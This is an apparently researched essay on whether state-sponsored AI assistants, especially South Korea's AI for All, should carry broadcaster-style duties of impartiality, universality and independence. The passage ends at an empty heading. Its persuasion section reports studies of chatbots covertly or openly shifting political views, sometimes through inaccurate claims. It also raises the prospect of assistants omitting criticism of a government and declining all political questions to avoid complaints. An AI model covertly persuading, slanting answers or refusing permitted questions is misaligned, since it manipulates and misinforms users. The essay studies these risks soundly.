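# Public-service duties for state-sponsored AI assistants, and what public broadcasting teaches about them

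## What is a state-sponsored AI assistant, and what duties does it carry today?

A state-sponsored AI assistant is a conversational AI system that a government builds, commissions or pays for so the public can use it. South Korea plans to open three such assistants to everyone in the country on 15 December 2026. Malta pays for subscriptions to ChatGPT, a commercial assistant made by the American company OpenAI. Britain, Ukraine and Poland have developed assistants that explain government services and, in some cases, carry them out.

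Since the 1920s, many governments have funded radio and later television. In democracies, broadcasters that received this money usually had to treat political views fairly, reach the whole population and make their own editorial decisions. These are examples of public-service duties, which a provider carries in the public's interest, usually in return for public money or legal privilege. Whether AI assistants should carry them too depends partly on how an assistant works, because a person must be able to apply the duty at some point in the system.

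### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and estimates how likely each possible word fragment is to come next. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, often hundreds of times for a single answer. The pick usually involves a little chance, so two people who ask the same question can get different wording and sometimes different substance. There is no file of approved replies that a regulator could ask to read.

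Four layers shape which fragments a model rates as likely. The deepest is the training text. A developer starts with a model whose internal numbers are random and adjusts them over weeks or months until the model is good at predicting a huge body of web pages, books, news and computer code. SK Telecom's A.X K2, one of the models behind the Korean programme, has 688 billion of these numbers (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). Most of a model's ability with facts and languages comes from its training text. If that text holds ten articles from one side of a dispute for every one from the other, the model will tend to rate the first side's phrasing as more likely. Training costs too much to repeat just to correct one answer.

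After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Further training, called fine-tuning, turns it into something like an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or ask people (increasingly, other models) to compare two answers and then adjust the model's numbers to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Fine-tuning shapes much of the assistant's manner, including when it declines, how heavily it hedges, and whether it offers a view on abortion or sets out the main positions. The people who write the guidelines for those comparisons make the kinds of decisions a newsroom editor makes, but in advance and for all conversations at once.

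The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. It can be many pages long. An operator might tell the model to answer in Korean, to keep replies short, or to avoid recommending a political party. Users do not normally see the system prompt. An operator can change it in minutes, and the change affects all users from their next conversation on without altering the model itself.

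The last layer is retrieval, in which an assistant looks up documents and bases its answer on them. Software searches a collection, such as the open web or a single government site, and gives the model the passages it ranks most relevant, along with the question. This lets an assistant handle a benefit rule that changed last week, after its training ended. It also gives the people who choose the collection and the ranking a good deal of influence.

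A pensioner might ask an assistant how to claim the basic pension, and then whether the government has treated pensioners well. The accuracy of the first answer depends mostly on retrieval. It will probably be right if the assistant's collection contains the current official page, and probably wrong if it contains last year's. No page settles the second question. The fine-tuning and the system prompt largely determine whether the user gets an opinion, a survey of opinions or a polite refusal, while the training text and the retrieved news affect which opinions appear. An assistant can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, so a regulator can learn little about its fairness by testing its accuracy on pension rules.

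The layers often belong to different organisations. A government that trains its own model can control all four. One that rents a foreign company's model usually controls the system prompt and the retrieval, and accepts the rest as supplied. One that only buys subscriptions for its citizens may control none of them.

### Public broadcasters and their three duties

A public broadcaster has public funding and a public remit, and should be independent of the government. The BBC, for example, operates under a royal charter, is funded mainly by a licence fee that households pay, and has its own editors choose its stories. A state broadcaster, such as China Central Television, is one whose editorial line the government controls, whatever its legal form. A broadcaster can keep its charter, its board and its statutory promise of independence while people loyal to the government decide what leads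 the evening news. When a government or party gains lasting control in this way over an institution that should be independent of it, this is called capture. So we can't tell from a country's laws alone which kind of broadcaster it has, and the same is true of assistants.

Due impartiality is fairness between views to the degree that suits the subject and the kind of programme. A report on a contested tax bill should give the main opposing positions a proper hearing, but a report on the shape of the Earth needn't include an opposing view. A personal essay has more latitude than a news bulletin. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, states in its code that the standard does not mean equal time for every view. This makes the duty workable, but somebody has to judge which disputes are live and which views in them are significant.

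Universality is the duty to reach and serve everyone, whatever their income, location, language or disability. For broadcasters, reaching everyone meant building transmitters in thinly populated valleys where advertising would never have repaid the cost. Serving everyone meant providing subtitles, programmes in minority languages, and material for audiences that commercial stations found unprofitable. A service can do one without the other. A free chatbot, for example, may be available to everyone but work well only on new phones and in the capital's dialect.

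Editorial independence is the freedom to decide what to say without direction from government, owners or funders. Parliament may set the remit and budget of a state-funded broadcaster, and a regulator may penalise it after a broadcast that breaks the rules, but a minister may not direct daily decisions such as the running order of a news programme. This arrangement is called arm's length. For an AI assistant, the comparable decisions are in the fine-tuning guidelines, the system prompt and the choice of documents for retrieval, so a rule that only protects individual answers from interference would protect very little.

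### Models, guides and subscriptions

Existing projects fall into four kinds: a publicly funded open model, a guide to government services, a subsidised commercial product and a general chatbot for everyone. They differ a good deal in how much control the sponsor has over the layers and in how much political conversation they are likely to handle.

Switzerland has funded a model, Apertus, and left others to build services on it. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its training data and methods open to inspection. A written Swiss AI Charter guided its fine-tuning. Whoever builds an assistant on the model chooses the system prompt, the retrieval and the terms of use.

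Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built GOV.UK Chat at public expense as a guide to government services. In a trial that opened in November 2024 for up to 15,000 business users, software retrieved passages from GOV.UK pages and OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote answers from them. So civil servants controlled the system prompt and the retrieval, while an American company controlled the training and fine-tuning.

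Most of GOV.UK Chat's neutrality comes from older rules. The Civil Service Code requires officials to act impartially and to serve governments of different parties equally well, and guidance on government communications forbids party-political material at public expense. These rules bind officials, not the model, and their drafters did not have chatbots in mind. Still, a department would have to answer under them for an assistant that praised the governing party. The rules do not amount to due impartiality in the broadcaster's sense, because the assistant is expected to state government policy correctly but not to add the opposition's case against it.

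Accuracy is harder to achieve. After an earlier pilot in 2023, the Government Digital Service concluded that the answers fell short of the standard a government site needs and that a few contained made-up information. A person misled by official information can complain to the department and then, through a member of parliament, to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. That route suits a complaint about a wrong answer on tax registration, but it offers little to someone who thinks the answers are biased across thousands of conversations, because each user sees only a handful of them.

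Ukraine's Diia.AI provides services as well as explaining them. The Ministry of Digital Transformation launched it in September 2025 on Diia, the state's portal for documents and services, and users can obtain an income certificate within the conversation. It runs on Google's Gemini. Poland's assistant, in the state's identity app mObywatel, instead runs on PLLuM, a family of Polish language models that a consortium of research institutes developed with ministry money, so Polish public bodies have a hand in all four layers. In both countries a ministry is in effect the publisher. Demanding editorial independence from the government makes little sense while such a service handles only certificates and forms, but it would matter if users began asking political questions and the assistant began answering them.

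Malta's government pays for a year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, for people who complete a course in using AI. It leaves control of the assistant to OpenAI, which supplies the model, fine-tunes it, writes the system prompt and runs the retrieval. OpenAI's standard terms of use warn that output may be inaccurate and that users should not treat it as their only source of truth. The relevant text on neutrality is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which calls for an objective point of view by default. The Model Spec is company policy, and OpenAI can revise it without consulting the Maltese government.

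Unless the Maltese government negotiated its own terms, no Maltese institution can require a change in how ChatGPT handles Maltese politics. A dissatisfied user has only OpenAI's feedback channels and whatever European consumer and data law provides. Maltese ministers also have no obvious way to alter an answer, an advantage that a broadcaster under pressure may lack. But this independence is a side effect of buying the service from OpenAI, and a large customer can hint that it may not renew.

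### South Korea's AI for All

The Korean programme goes furthest, because it offers a general chatbot to a whole population under a government brand. According to *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), the science ministry announced on 13 July a free chatbot with no usage limits and an agent (software that acts on the user's behalf) to find public services and help people apply for them. The stated aims were to narrow the digital divide and to reduce reliance on foreign companies, which might raise prices or withdraw a service. About 23 million people in the country already used generative AI, but only some 2 million of them paid for it, according to *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026). The programme was aimed mainly at the other 21 million.

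On 28 August the ministry chose three of the six consortia that applied. The telecommunications companies SK Telecom and KT each lead one, and Kakao, which owns the country's dominant messaging app, leads the third. Nam reported that the ministry did not disclose scores or rankings, at the applicants' request. Each service builds on a habit people already have. 파이낸셜뉴스's *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (2026) reports that people can call or text SK Telecom's assistant without installing an app, and that the company intends it particularly for older people. KT is putting its assistant on the web portal Daum and on internet television, and Kakao is putting one in its messaging app.

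All three will show the shared brand, "AI for All", next to their own names. This is meant to publicize the government's AI policy while keeping the companies distinct, according to 김 (2026) in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*. A user who asks about the government will therefore see the government's label on the same screen as the answer.

#### Whose models

The requirements on models are the most precise part of the programme, but reports of them appear to conflict. Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, gave a quota of 50 per cent domestic models, while Kim and Han gave 80. Both figures fit the fuller account by Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*. Qualifying Korean models must make up at least half of a service's model use, and models from other Korean companies at least another 30 per cent, which leaves at most a fifth for anything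 else. Pranab Baruah, a policy analyst whom Han interviewed, called the scheme "essentially an industrial policy". The quotas support that description because they depend on who made a model, not on what it produces.

They do affect impartiality, though probably unintentionally. Each consortium has to run several models behind one chat window. SK Telecom's will mainly use its own A.X K2 but also models from Upstage AI, Motif Technologies and LG AI Research, Nam reported, and Kakao's will combine its own Kanana with LG's. Two questions from the same user may go to models with different fine-tuning, so anybody testing a service for slant has to test each model and the rule that assigns questions to them. SK Telecom and Kakao both use LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, and SK Telecom and KT both use Motif 3, so the three competing services will give the public less variety in answers than if they shared no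 models.

#### The launch, the price and the money

The launch is still set for 15 December, which the ministry confirmed in a statement carried on 2 December by The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* (유, 2026) reported that the trial version, which the ministry had planned for late September, began as a closed test on 16 October. The service planned for launch day has also changed somewhat since July. A general chatbot will come first, and specialised agents for jobs such as booking train tickets will follow in 2027. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the cabinet on 1 December that the finished version may not arrive until 2027.

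Bae and President Lee Jae Myung disagree about whether the service should be free. At that same cabinet meeting, Bae presented free use as its chief advantage, and Lee replied that free provision was "not very desirable". Lee instead suggested coupons that citizens would spend on the assistant of their choice, and a "data dividend" that would reward them for the data their use generates (김, 2026, *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*). 전자신문's *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (2026) reported that Lee worried that people undervalue what is free and that companies on a fixed operating subsidy have no reason to work hard. It also raised the possibility of a subscription that the state refunds in local currency. A day later, Bae repeated in public that the services would be free. They will therefore most likely be free at launch, although the president wants to replace that pricing model.

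Coupons would affect independence as well as price. A company whose income depends on users' choices is less exposed to the ministry's annual funding decisions than a company that relies on a direct grant. The ministry would still decide which companies may redeem the coupons, and a government can use that power to pressure them too.

How long the public money will last is less settled than some reports imply. The government supplies 512 Nvidia B200 processors to run the models in 2026 and contributes to running costs from 2027. Han wrote that the government would cover the nationwide operating costs, but Nam, whose report of the selection is closer to the ministry's announcement, wrote that it would cover part of them. According to the summary line of Stan's article, the programme runs through 2030. Kim and Han gave no year, and reported that support will shrink once the platforms have users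 and revenue of their own. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, similarly said in July that the state carries the early risk and leaves when the market can sustain itself, as 최 (2026) reported in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장*.

The two versions are compatible if the programme ends by 2030 at the latest and the companies' revenue determines how quickly withdrawal happens before then. No official statement confirms that reading, so the date deserves little weight. It is safer to say that Korea has promised a start to the programme and a condition for withdrawal. This would be an odd arrangement for a public broadcaster, since nobody expects the BBC to replace the licence fee with revenue from customers. It also raises the question of what happens to any public-service duty when the public money stops.

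#### What the operators owe the public

From July to December, ministers, legislators and reporters described the tender's requirements for models, chips, access and public agents. None of the accounts cited above describes a clause on political neutrality, a minimum standard of accuracy, or a guarantee that the operators can decide their answers without direction from the ministry. The agreements could still contain such terms, since news reports leave out most of a contract, but the government has not promoted any.

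There is also no sign of an arm's-length body. The ministry selected the operators and supplies the chips. According to *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026), it also planned to inspect the trial services itself, behind closed doors, on 16 October. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which discusses privacy and safeguards with the consortia, exists to promote the industry. A red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave before the public can, has been testing the services, and the ministry is setting up another team to collect users' opinions. Both are useful, but so far as the reports show, neither is independent of the ministry or has a published standard to measure against. KT's consortium includes a public broadcaster, the Korea Educational Broadcasting System, but no report suggests that the broadcaster's obligations extend to KT's chatbot.

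Complaints have received more attention because of Kim Jang-kyum, a legislator from the opposition People Power Party. In a parliamentary audit on 23 October, Kim raised the hypothetical case of an elderly person who loses money because an assistant explained the basic pension wrongly, and asked who would compensate that person when several companies and models are behind each answer. 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나* reported that the National Assembly's research service thought it difficult for the state to compensate users directly, and that Kim expected the name "AI for All" to lead people to assume the state would. Bae answered that each service has an operator, whatever models it uses, and promised a clear division of responsibility among the companies.

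The ministry said in a written follow-up that it plans to negotiate terms of use requiring the companies to receive and investigate reports of harm and deal with compensation, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진⋯이용내역 공개하는 쪽으로*. It is also considering a way for users to see or obtain records of their own conversations as evidence. Kim wants that access required by law, not just recommended.

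These plans come closest to a complaints clause, and they would help the pensioner with the wrong form. They would not cover the traditional complaint to a broadcaster, that a programme was unfair, because a person who gets a slanted summary of an election issue has suffered no loss that a company could compensate. The companies would also be judging complaints against themselves.

Other Korean texts address the subject indirectly. *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026), the national AI ethics principles that government ministries jointly issued in August, lists false and manipulated information that threatens democratic decision-making among current problems. The principles address everyone who develops or uses AI, and the reporting on AI for All does not connect them to the operators' terms. *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (김, 2026) reports that twelve legislators introduced a bill in September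 that would entitle people to use public AI services without discrimination and to demand an explanation or a review of an AI's judgement. Equal access of this kind is close to universality, but the right to a review is better suited to challenging a refused benefit than a biased conversation.

The third is a proposed law on protecting users of AI services, which the country's broadcasting, media and communications commission is preparing. Researchers presented an outline at an event on 30 November. According to 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장*, the law would forbid every provider from distorting an AI's results for the benefit of the provider or a third party, among other acts, and breaches could bring fines in proportion to revenue. If a governing party counts as a third party, this would be a partial ban on political slant, and it would apply to both AI for All and foreign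 assistants. The wording suggests a concern with commercial steering, such as a shopping answer that favours a partner's goods. The ban would also require proof that somebody benefited, which a breach of due impartiality does not. The proposal is still some way from becoming law. At the same event, Shin Hye-jin, a senior prosecutor who wants clear liability for AI developers, expected consultation between ministries alone to take years.

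## Why were broadcasters given public-service duties, and do the reasons apply to assistants?

Lawmakers and courts had four main reasons for putting duties on broadcasters: radio frequencies were scarce, a mass medium could sway opinion, markets served some audiences badly, and some broadcasters took public money. A country can accept some of these reasons and reject others, and the reasons do not all support the same duty. Market failure, for example, is a good reason to require universality but a weak reason to require impartiality.

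### Britain and America in the 1920s and 1930s

Britain gave one institution a monopoly on broadcasting. Wireless manufacturers formed the British Broadcasting Company in 1922, under a Post Office licence, so that people who bought their sets would have something to hear. At the start of 1927 the government replaced it with a public corporation, the BBC. John Reith, its first director general, said its purpose was to educate, inform and entertain.

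The United States left stations in private hands. A 1912 law let nearly anyone transmit, which led to chaos, according to the history in the Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, tried to penalise the Zenith Radio Corporation for using an unauthorised frequency, but in 1926 a court held that the law gave him no such power. Hoover asked the industry to regulate itself, but most of it ignored the request. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission to assign frequencies to stations that served the public "convenience, interest, or necessity". Advertising would pay for most programmes. In 1934 the Senate rejected a proposal to set aside a quarter of the channels for non-profit stations, and Congress gave the commission's work to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

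American broadcasters had public-service duties as a condition of holding a licence, while the British broadcaster's duties came with its creation and funding. State-sponsored assistants are closer to the British case, because a government builds or pays for them.

Britain chose public broadcasting partly for political reasons. Des Freedman, in *Neither private property nor public service*, points out that no popular movement had asked for it. Governments after the First World War worried about Bolshevik propaganda and military use of the airwaves, and a monopoly nominally outside politics helped with both. On this account, universality had less to do with fairness than with ensuring that the new service reached everyone. During the General Strike of 1926, when the BBC was still a company, Reith wrote in his diary that the government knew it could trust the broadcaster "not to be really impartial".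 Freedman also argues that public service helps contain discontent by giving it an acceptable outlet, and he cites research that found the BBC failed to challenge the consensus over Suez, the miners' strike, the Iraq war and the 2008 financial crisis.

This argument is a problem for anyone who wants to put the same duties on assistants. A polite, officially balanced chatbot on every phone could teach a whole population which opinions are reasonable, and a government might want that. But Freedman's evidence shows only that a broadcaster with public-service duties can still defer to power. Freedman does not compare the BBC's coverage with commercial coverage of the same events, so we can't tell whether the duties increased or reduced that deference. A government could also contain dissent with an assistant that had no duties, and critics would then have no standard to hold the assistant to.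 Freedman argues for keeping public media and giving the public real power over them. That power matters for impartiality, because a panel of establishment figures would probably overlook views that the establishment dislikes.

### Scarce spectrum and the fairness doctrine

In 1929 the Federal Radio Commission declared that the public interest required "ample play for the free and fair competition of opposing views". This grew into the fairness doctrine. For some years in the 1940s the FCC barred stations from broadcasting their owners' opinions. By 1949 the doctrine required stations to cover public issues adequately and to reflect opposing views accurately in that coverage. If no sponsor would pay for the other side, the station had to carry it at its own expense.

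The case that tested the doctrine began in November 1964, when the Pennsylvania radio station WGCB carried a 15-minute broadcast by the preacher Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. He said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to provide the time.

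The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1969. It reasoned that the government had licensed a few people to use a scarce resource and denied it to everyone else, so the licence holders could not claim a constitutional right to shut out other views. The court called the rights of viewers and listeners "paramount". Broadcasters had warned that they would avoid controversy if they had to give away time for replies. The court considered this speculative and added that the FCC could act against stations that avoided controversial issues.

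Newspapers never had such a duty. In 1974 the same court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers, even though many cities had only one daily paper by then.

By the 1980s that contrast had become hard to defend. Radio and television stations outnumbered daily newspapers by more than five to one, as Reason's *Broadcasters in Bondage* pointed out, and cable and satellite were adding more channels. In 1985 the FCC concluded in a report that the doctrine harmed the public interest and violated freedom of speech. A peace group in Syracuse had complained that a television station ran advertisements for a nuclear power plant without giving the opposing case. According to a Justice Department brief, an appeals court told the FCC in 1987 to consider the station's constitutional defence unless the commission found that enforcing the doctrine was against the public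 interest. On 4 August 1987 the commissioners voted 4–0 to drop the doctrine.

In repealing the fairness doctrine, the FCC cited increased competition, concerns about free speech, and evidence that the doctrine had chilled speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*. The courts let the repeal stand, but none reviewed the FCC's view that the doctrine was unconstitutional.

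#### Did the doctrine chill speech?

A station that broadcast one side of a dispute might have to give away airtime it could have sold, and pay lawyers if somebody complained. It could avoid both costs by not covering the dispute at all. In principle, the duty to cover public issues prevented this, but the FCC seldom enforced it.

If the doctrine had been holding back debate, coverage should have grown after its repeal in 1987. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported a study by Essential Information, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, which found that commercial stations gave 51 per cent less time to issue-oriented public affairs in 1988 than in 1979. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the repeal, because the doctrine was in force for most of that period and the FCC also lifted other programming rules during it. Talk radio did grow quickly after 1987. The libertarian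 Cato Institute linked changes in radio to deregulation that began in 1981 and included the repeal, but music stations were also moving to FM at the time, which left AM stations looking for something else to broadcast. The doctrine probably did discourage some opinionated programmes, but neither side has clear evidence of how many.

#### Scarcity and chill in assistants

Spectrum scarcity does not apply to assistants, because chatbots don't interfere with one another as two stations on the same frequency can. South Korea's science ministry did ration processors, giving them to three of six applicants. But the other three may still buy processors and launch a chatbot, whereas an applicant without a broadcasting licence could not lawfully broadcast. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, but this is closer to the situation of newspapers in 1974, which American courts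 did not accept as a reason for a right of reply.

The chilling effect of a fairness duty applies better to assistants. An operator under such a duty could have its assistant decline every political question, much as a station could air quiz shows instead of covering public issues. An extra paragraph costs the operator almost nothing, whereas the station lost airtime it could have sold. But the operator would still fear complaints, and refusing to answer is an easy way to avoid them. A fairness duty for assistants would therefore need the neglected half of the old doctrine, the duty to address public issues at all, and somebody would have to enforce it.

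Officials can also turn a fairness rule against their critics. Some members of the Reagan administration wanted to keep the fairness doctrine because they believed it restrained broadcast journalists from attacking the president's policies, according to the Reagan Library's *Fairness Doctrine*. More recently, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE, an American free-speech group, argues that the constitution protects an assistant's output from such pressure. The attorney general had to rely on consumer-protection law, and a general fairness rule would have given him a much stronger basis for his threat. This is a good reason to keep enforcement away from politicians and to exempt private assistants that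 take no public money from the duty.

### Power over opinion

When governments first acted on broadcasting's power over opinion, nobody had measured it. Researchers have been quicker to measure what assistants can do.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with a model told to change their mind. On average, a persuasive conversation moved their ratings 9.4 points further than those of a control group. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which suggests that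 conversation adds something a broadcast lacks. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Models told to argue with facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. The same instruction could also reduce accuracy. Under it, 62 per cent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. A government that controls only the system prompt can therefore still use an assistant to persuade people effectively.

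In the same month, *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on real elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. By comparison, political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). All the chatbots were instructed to stay factual, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, so even-handed instructions evidently do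 not guarantee that a model will be equally accurate for both sides.

These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers recruited people for a political conversation, and Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The effects also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, some of them world champions. But when they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

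The effect shrinks even more when persuasion is hidden in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on basic income, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the smaller figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One cause was that the hidden persuader had few chances to bring up basic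 income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and never with four in ten users in its group.

A government that slipped propaganda into answers about recipes would therefore probably achieve little. But people will ask a state-sponsored assistant about pensions, taxes and benefits, so it should have more chances to influence them than the chatbot in this experiment had. None of these studies tested an assistant that leaves out criticism when a user asks about the government's record, which seems a more likely failure than open campaigning. Small shifts can also matter in a close election, and South Korea's 2022 presidential election was decided by 0.73 percentage points. However, Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to work less well in a prominent election than on basic income. The risk of influence is a reasonable ground for requiring impartiality when people ask about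 politics, but a weak one for requiring it in the rest of what an assistant does.

#### Is an assistant only a tool?

One objection is that an assistant is a tool, like a calculator, and so needs no duty of impartiality. A broadcaster decides what millions of people will see, whereas the user of an assistant chooses the question, can ask for the other side, and can request a one-sided speech if the task requires it. Public libraries already lend partisan books without having to answer for their contents. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) suggests that public AI could take a similar form, with library-like organisations offering access to a variety of models.

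The calculator is a poor comparison because two working calculators agree, while two assistants may well disagree about whether the government has treated pensioners fairly. Lin's experiments also show that an operator can make a chatbot favour either candidate by changing its instructions. The library comparison is better, but a library's readers choose among books by named authors, while an assistant selects sources and condenses them into a single answer. Librarians also accept a duty to represent different sides of disputed questions, as the American Library Association has told libraries to do since 1939. The objection is strongest for an open model such as Apertus, or for a service that lets people choose among models and compare the answers.

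#### Would competition do the job better?

Competition was one of the FCC's reasons for dropping the fairness doctrine, and there is some evidence that it could restrain assistants too. Users in the stealth experiment rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than a control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased. Orchinik and Rand found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) that a short warning before the conversation gives some protection. If users can easily switch between several assistants, a slanted one should lose users and influence. This would not require a regulator to define fairness, so there would be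 no official definition for a minister to control.

This is a strong argument against putting duties on every assistant, but it is weaker for one that the state pays for. Users' ratings changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations, and neither their trust in the chatbot nor their use of it measurably fell, though the researchers were paying them to keep using it. Users also have to notice a slant before they can leave because of it, and a missing criticism is harder to notice than an unwanted argument. A subsidy further weakens the pressure to keep users, because an operator with public money can afford to lose some. In Korea, the overlap between the three services' models weakens it too.

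### Markets that leave people out

An analogue broadcast cost the same whether a thousand people listened or a million, and a station had no practical way to charge each listener. Commercial stations therefore sold advertising, and advertisers paid more for larger and richer audiences. A programme that a small group would value highly could lose its place to one that a large group mildly enjoyed. Public funding was a way to make programmes for the smaller group anyway. Some researchers also credit public broadcasters with raising public knowledge.

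Assistants differ from broadcasting in both respects. Every answer uses computing time, so each additional user costs the operator money, and the operator can easily require a subscription. The market can still fail in other ways, since companies have little commercial reason to serve people who can't pay or whose language has few speakers.

Users are also poor judges of whether the information they get is accurate. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If customers can't tell good information from bad, they won't reliably reward the companies that supply good information. This supports public spending on an accurate assistant that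 everybody can use. It does little to justify a duty of impartiality on questions of value, which often have no correct answer for the market to undersupply.

### Public money

It would be wrong for a government to pay for an assistant and use its answers to favour itself, for example by having it praise the government's record, even if nobody believed the praise. Taxpayers of every party have to contribute, while the party in office controls the money only until it loses an election. If that party can spend everyone's money on influencing how voters judge it at elections, it gains an advantage that its rivals can't match and that their own supporters help to pay for.

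Several democracies already apply this principle to other media. It underlies Britain's rules on government communications, and in 1977 Germany's constitutional court ruled against the federal government for using public money to promote itself before an election. American public broadcasting shows that the principle can apply without scarcity. The 1967 law that set up federal funding called for objectivity and balance in programmes on controversial subjects. That provision remained after the fairness doctrine ended, although the FCC could not enforce it. Public funding did not give the state a right to silence the stations, and in 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on editorials by public stations.

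#### Is the assistant simply the government speaking?

A government might reply that its own assistant is government speech and doesn't have to be neutral. Governments have to take sides to do their job. A health ministry that urges people to get vaccinated doesn't have to print the case against vaccines, and a finance ministry may defend its budget. Voters chose the government to carry out a programme, and they can remove it if they dislike what it says. American constitutional law gives this argument weight. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a Utah city with a Ten Commandments monument in its park could refuse another religious group's monument, because permanent monuments in the park were the city's own speech. On this view, a ministry's chatbot is like a leaflet, which nobody expects to include the opposition's reply.

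The argument is convincing for a guide such as GOV.UK Chat, whose users come to find out what the official rules are, but it fits a general chatbot badly. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), a case about flags outside a city hall, the Supreme Court considered whether governments had traditionally used the medium to speak, whom the public would take to be speaking, and how far the government had controlled the message. Boston lost, mainly because it had exercised almost no control over the private groups' flags. Korea's AI for All would have similar trouble. Governments have not traditionally spoken through general chatbots, each service carries a company's name as well as the state's, and the companies' models write the answers. To claim the answers as its own speech, the ministry would have to show that it controls them, which is what its critics would fear.

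A government label alone would not make an assistant's output government speech. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the US Supreme Court refused to treat trademarks as government speech just because a federal office registers them, warning that governments could otherwise suppress views by putting an official seal on private speech. Even a state-owned broadcaster may have to be neutral between viewpoints. In 1998 the court allowed a public television network in Arkansas to leave a minor candidate out of a debate, but only because the network had excluded him for lack of support and not for his views.

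These rulings do not bind Korea or Britain, but their reasoning is useful elsewhere. Government speech is tolerable in a democracy partly because people can recognise it and hold the government responsible for it. Both are harder when a chatbot presents itself as a general source of information and answers each person in private.

#### Paying without choosing a side

A state can fund media without requiring impartial content. Norway and Sweden have long subsidised newspapers with open political leanings, and they avoid favouring the government by using general rules that take no account of a paper's politics. Assistants could be funded in the same way. If Koreans could spend President Lee's proposed coupons on any assistant that met politically neutral conditions, the state could support several outlooks without requiring each assistant to be impartial. Under AI for All in its present form,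 however, the ministry has chosen three operators and put the government's label on all of them, so the assistants' answers themselves have to be fair.

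## What would due impartiality require of a conversation?

Britain's rules on due impartiality are probably the most detailed anywhere, and broadcasters have tested them repeatedly in court. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to set standards for television and radio. Its impartiality standards are in Section Five of the Ofcom Broadcasting Code, which applies to commercial broadcasters and the BBC. Most of these rules assume that a regulator can watch the same programme as the audience, but a regulator can't watch a private conversation.

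### What the British rules require

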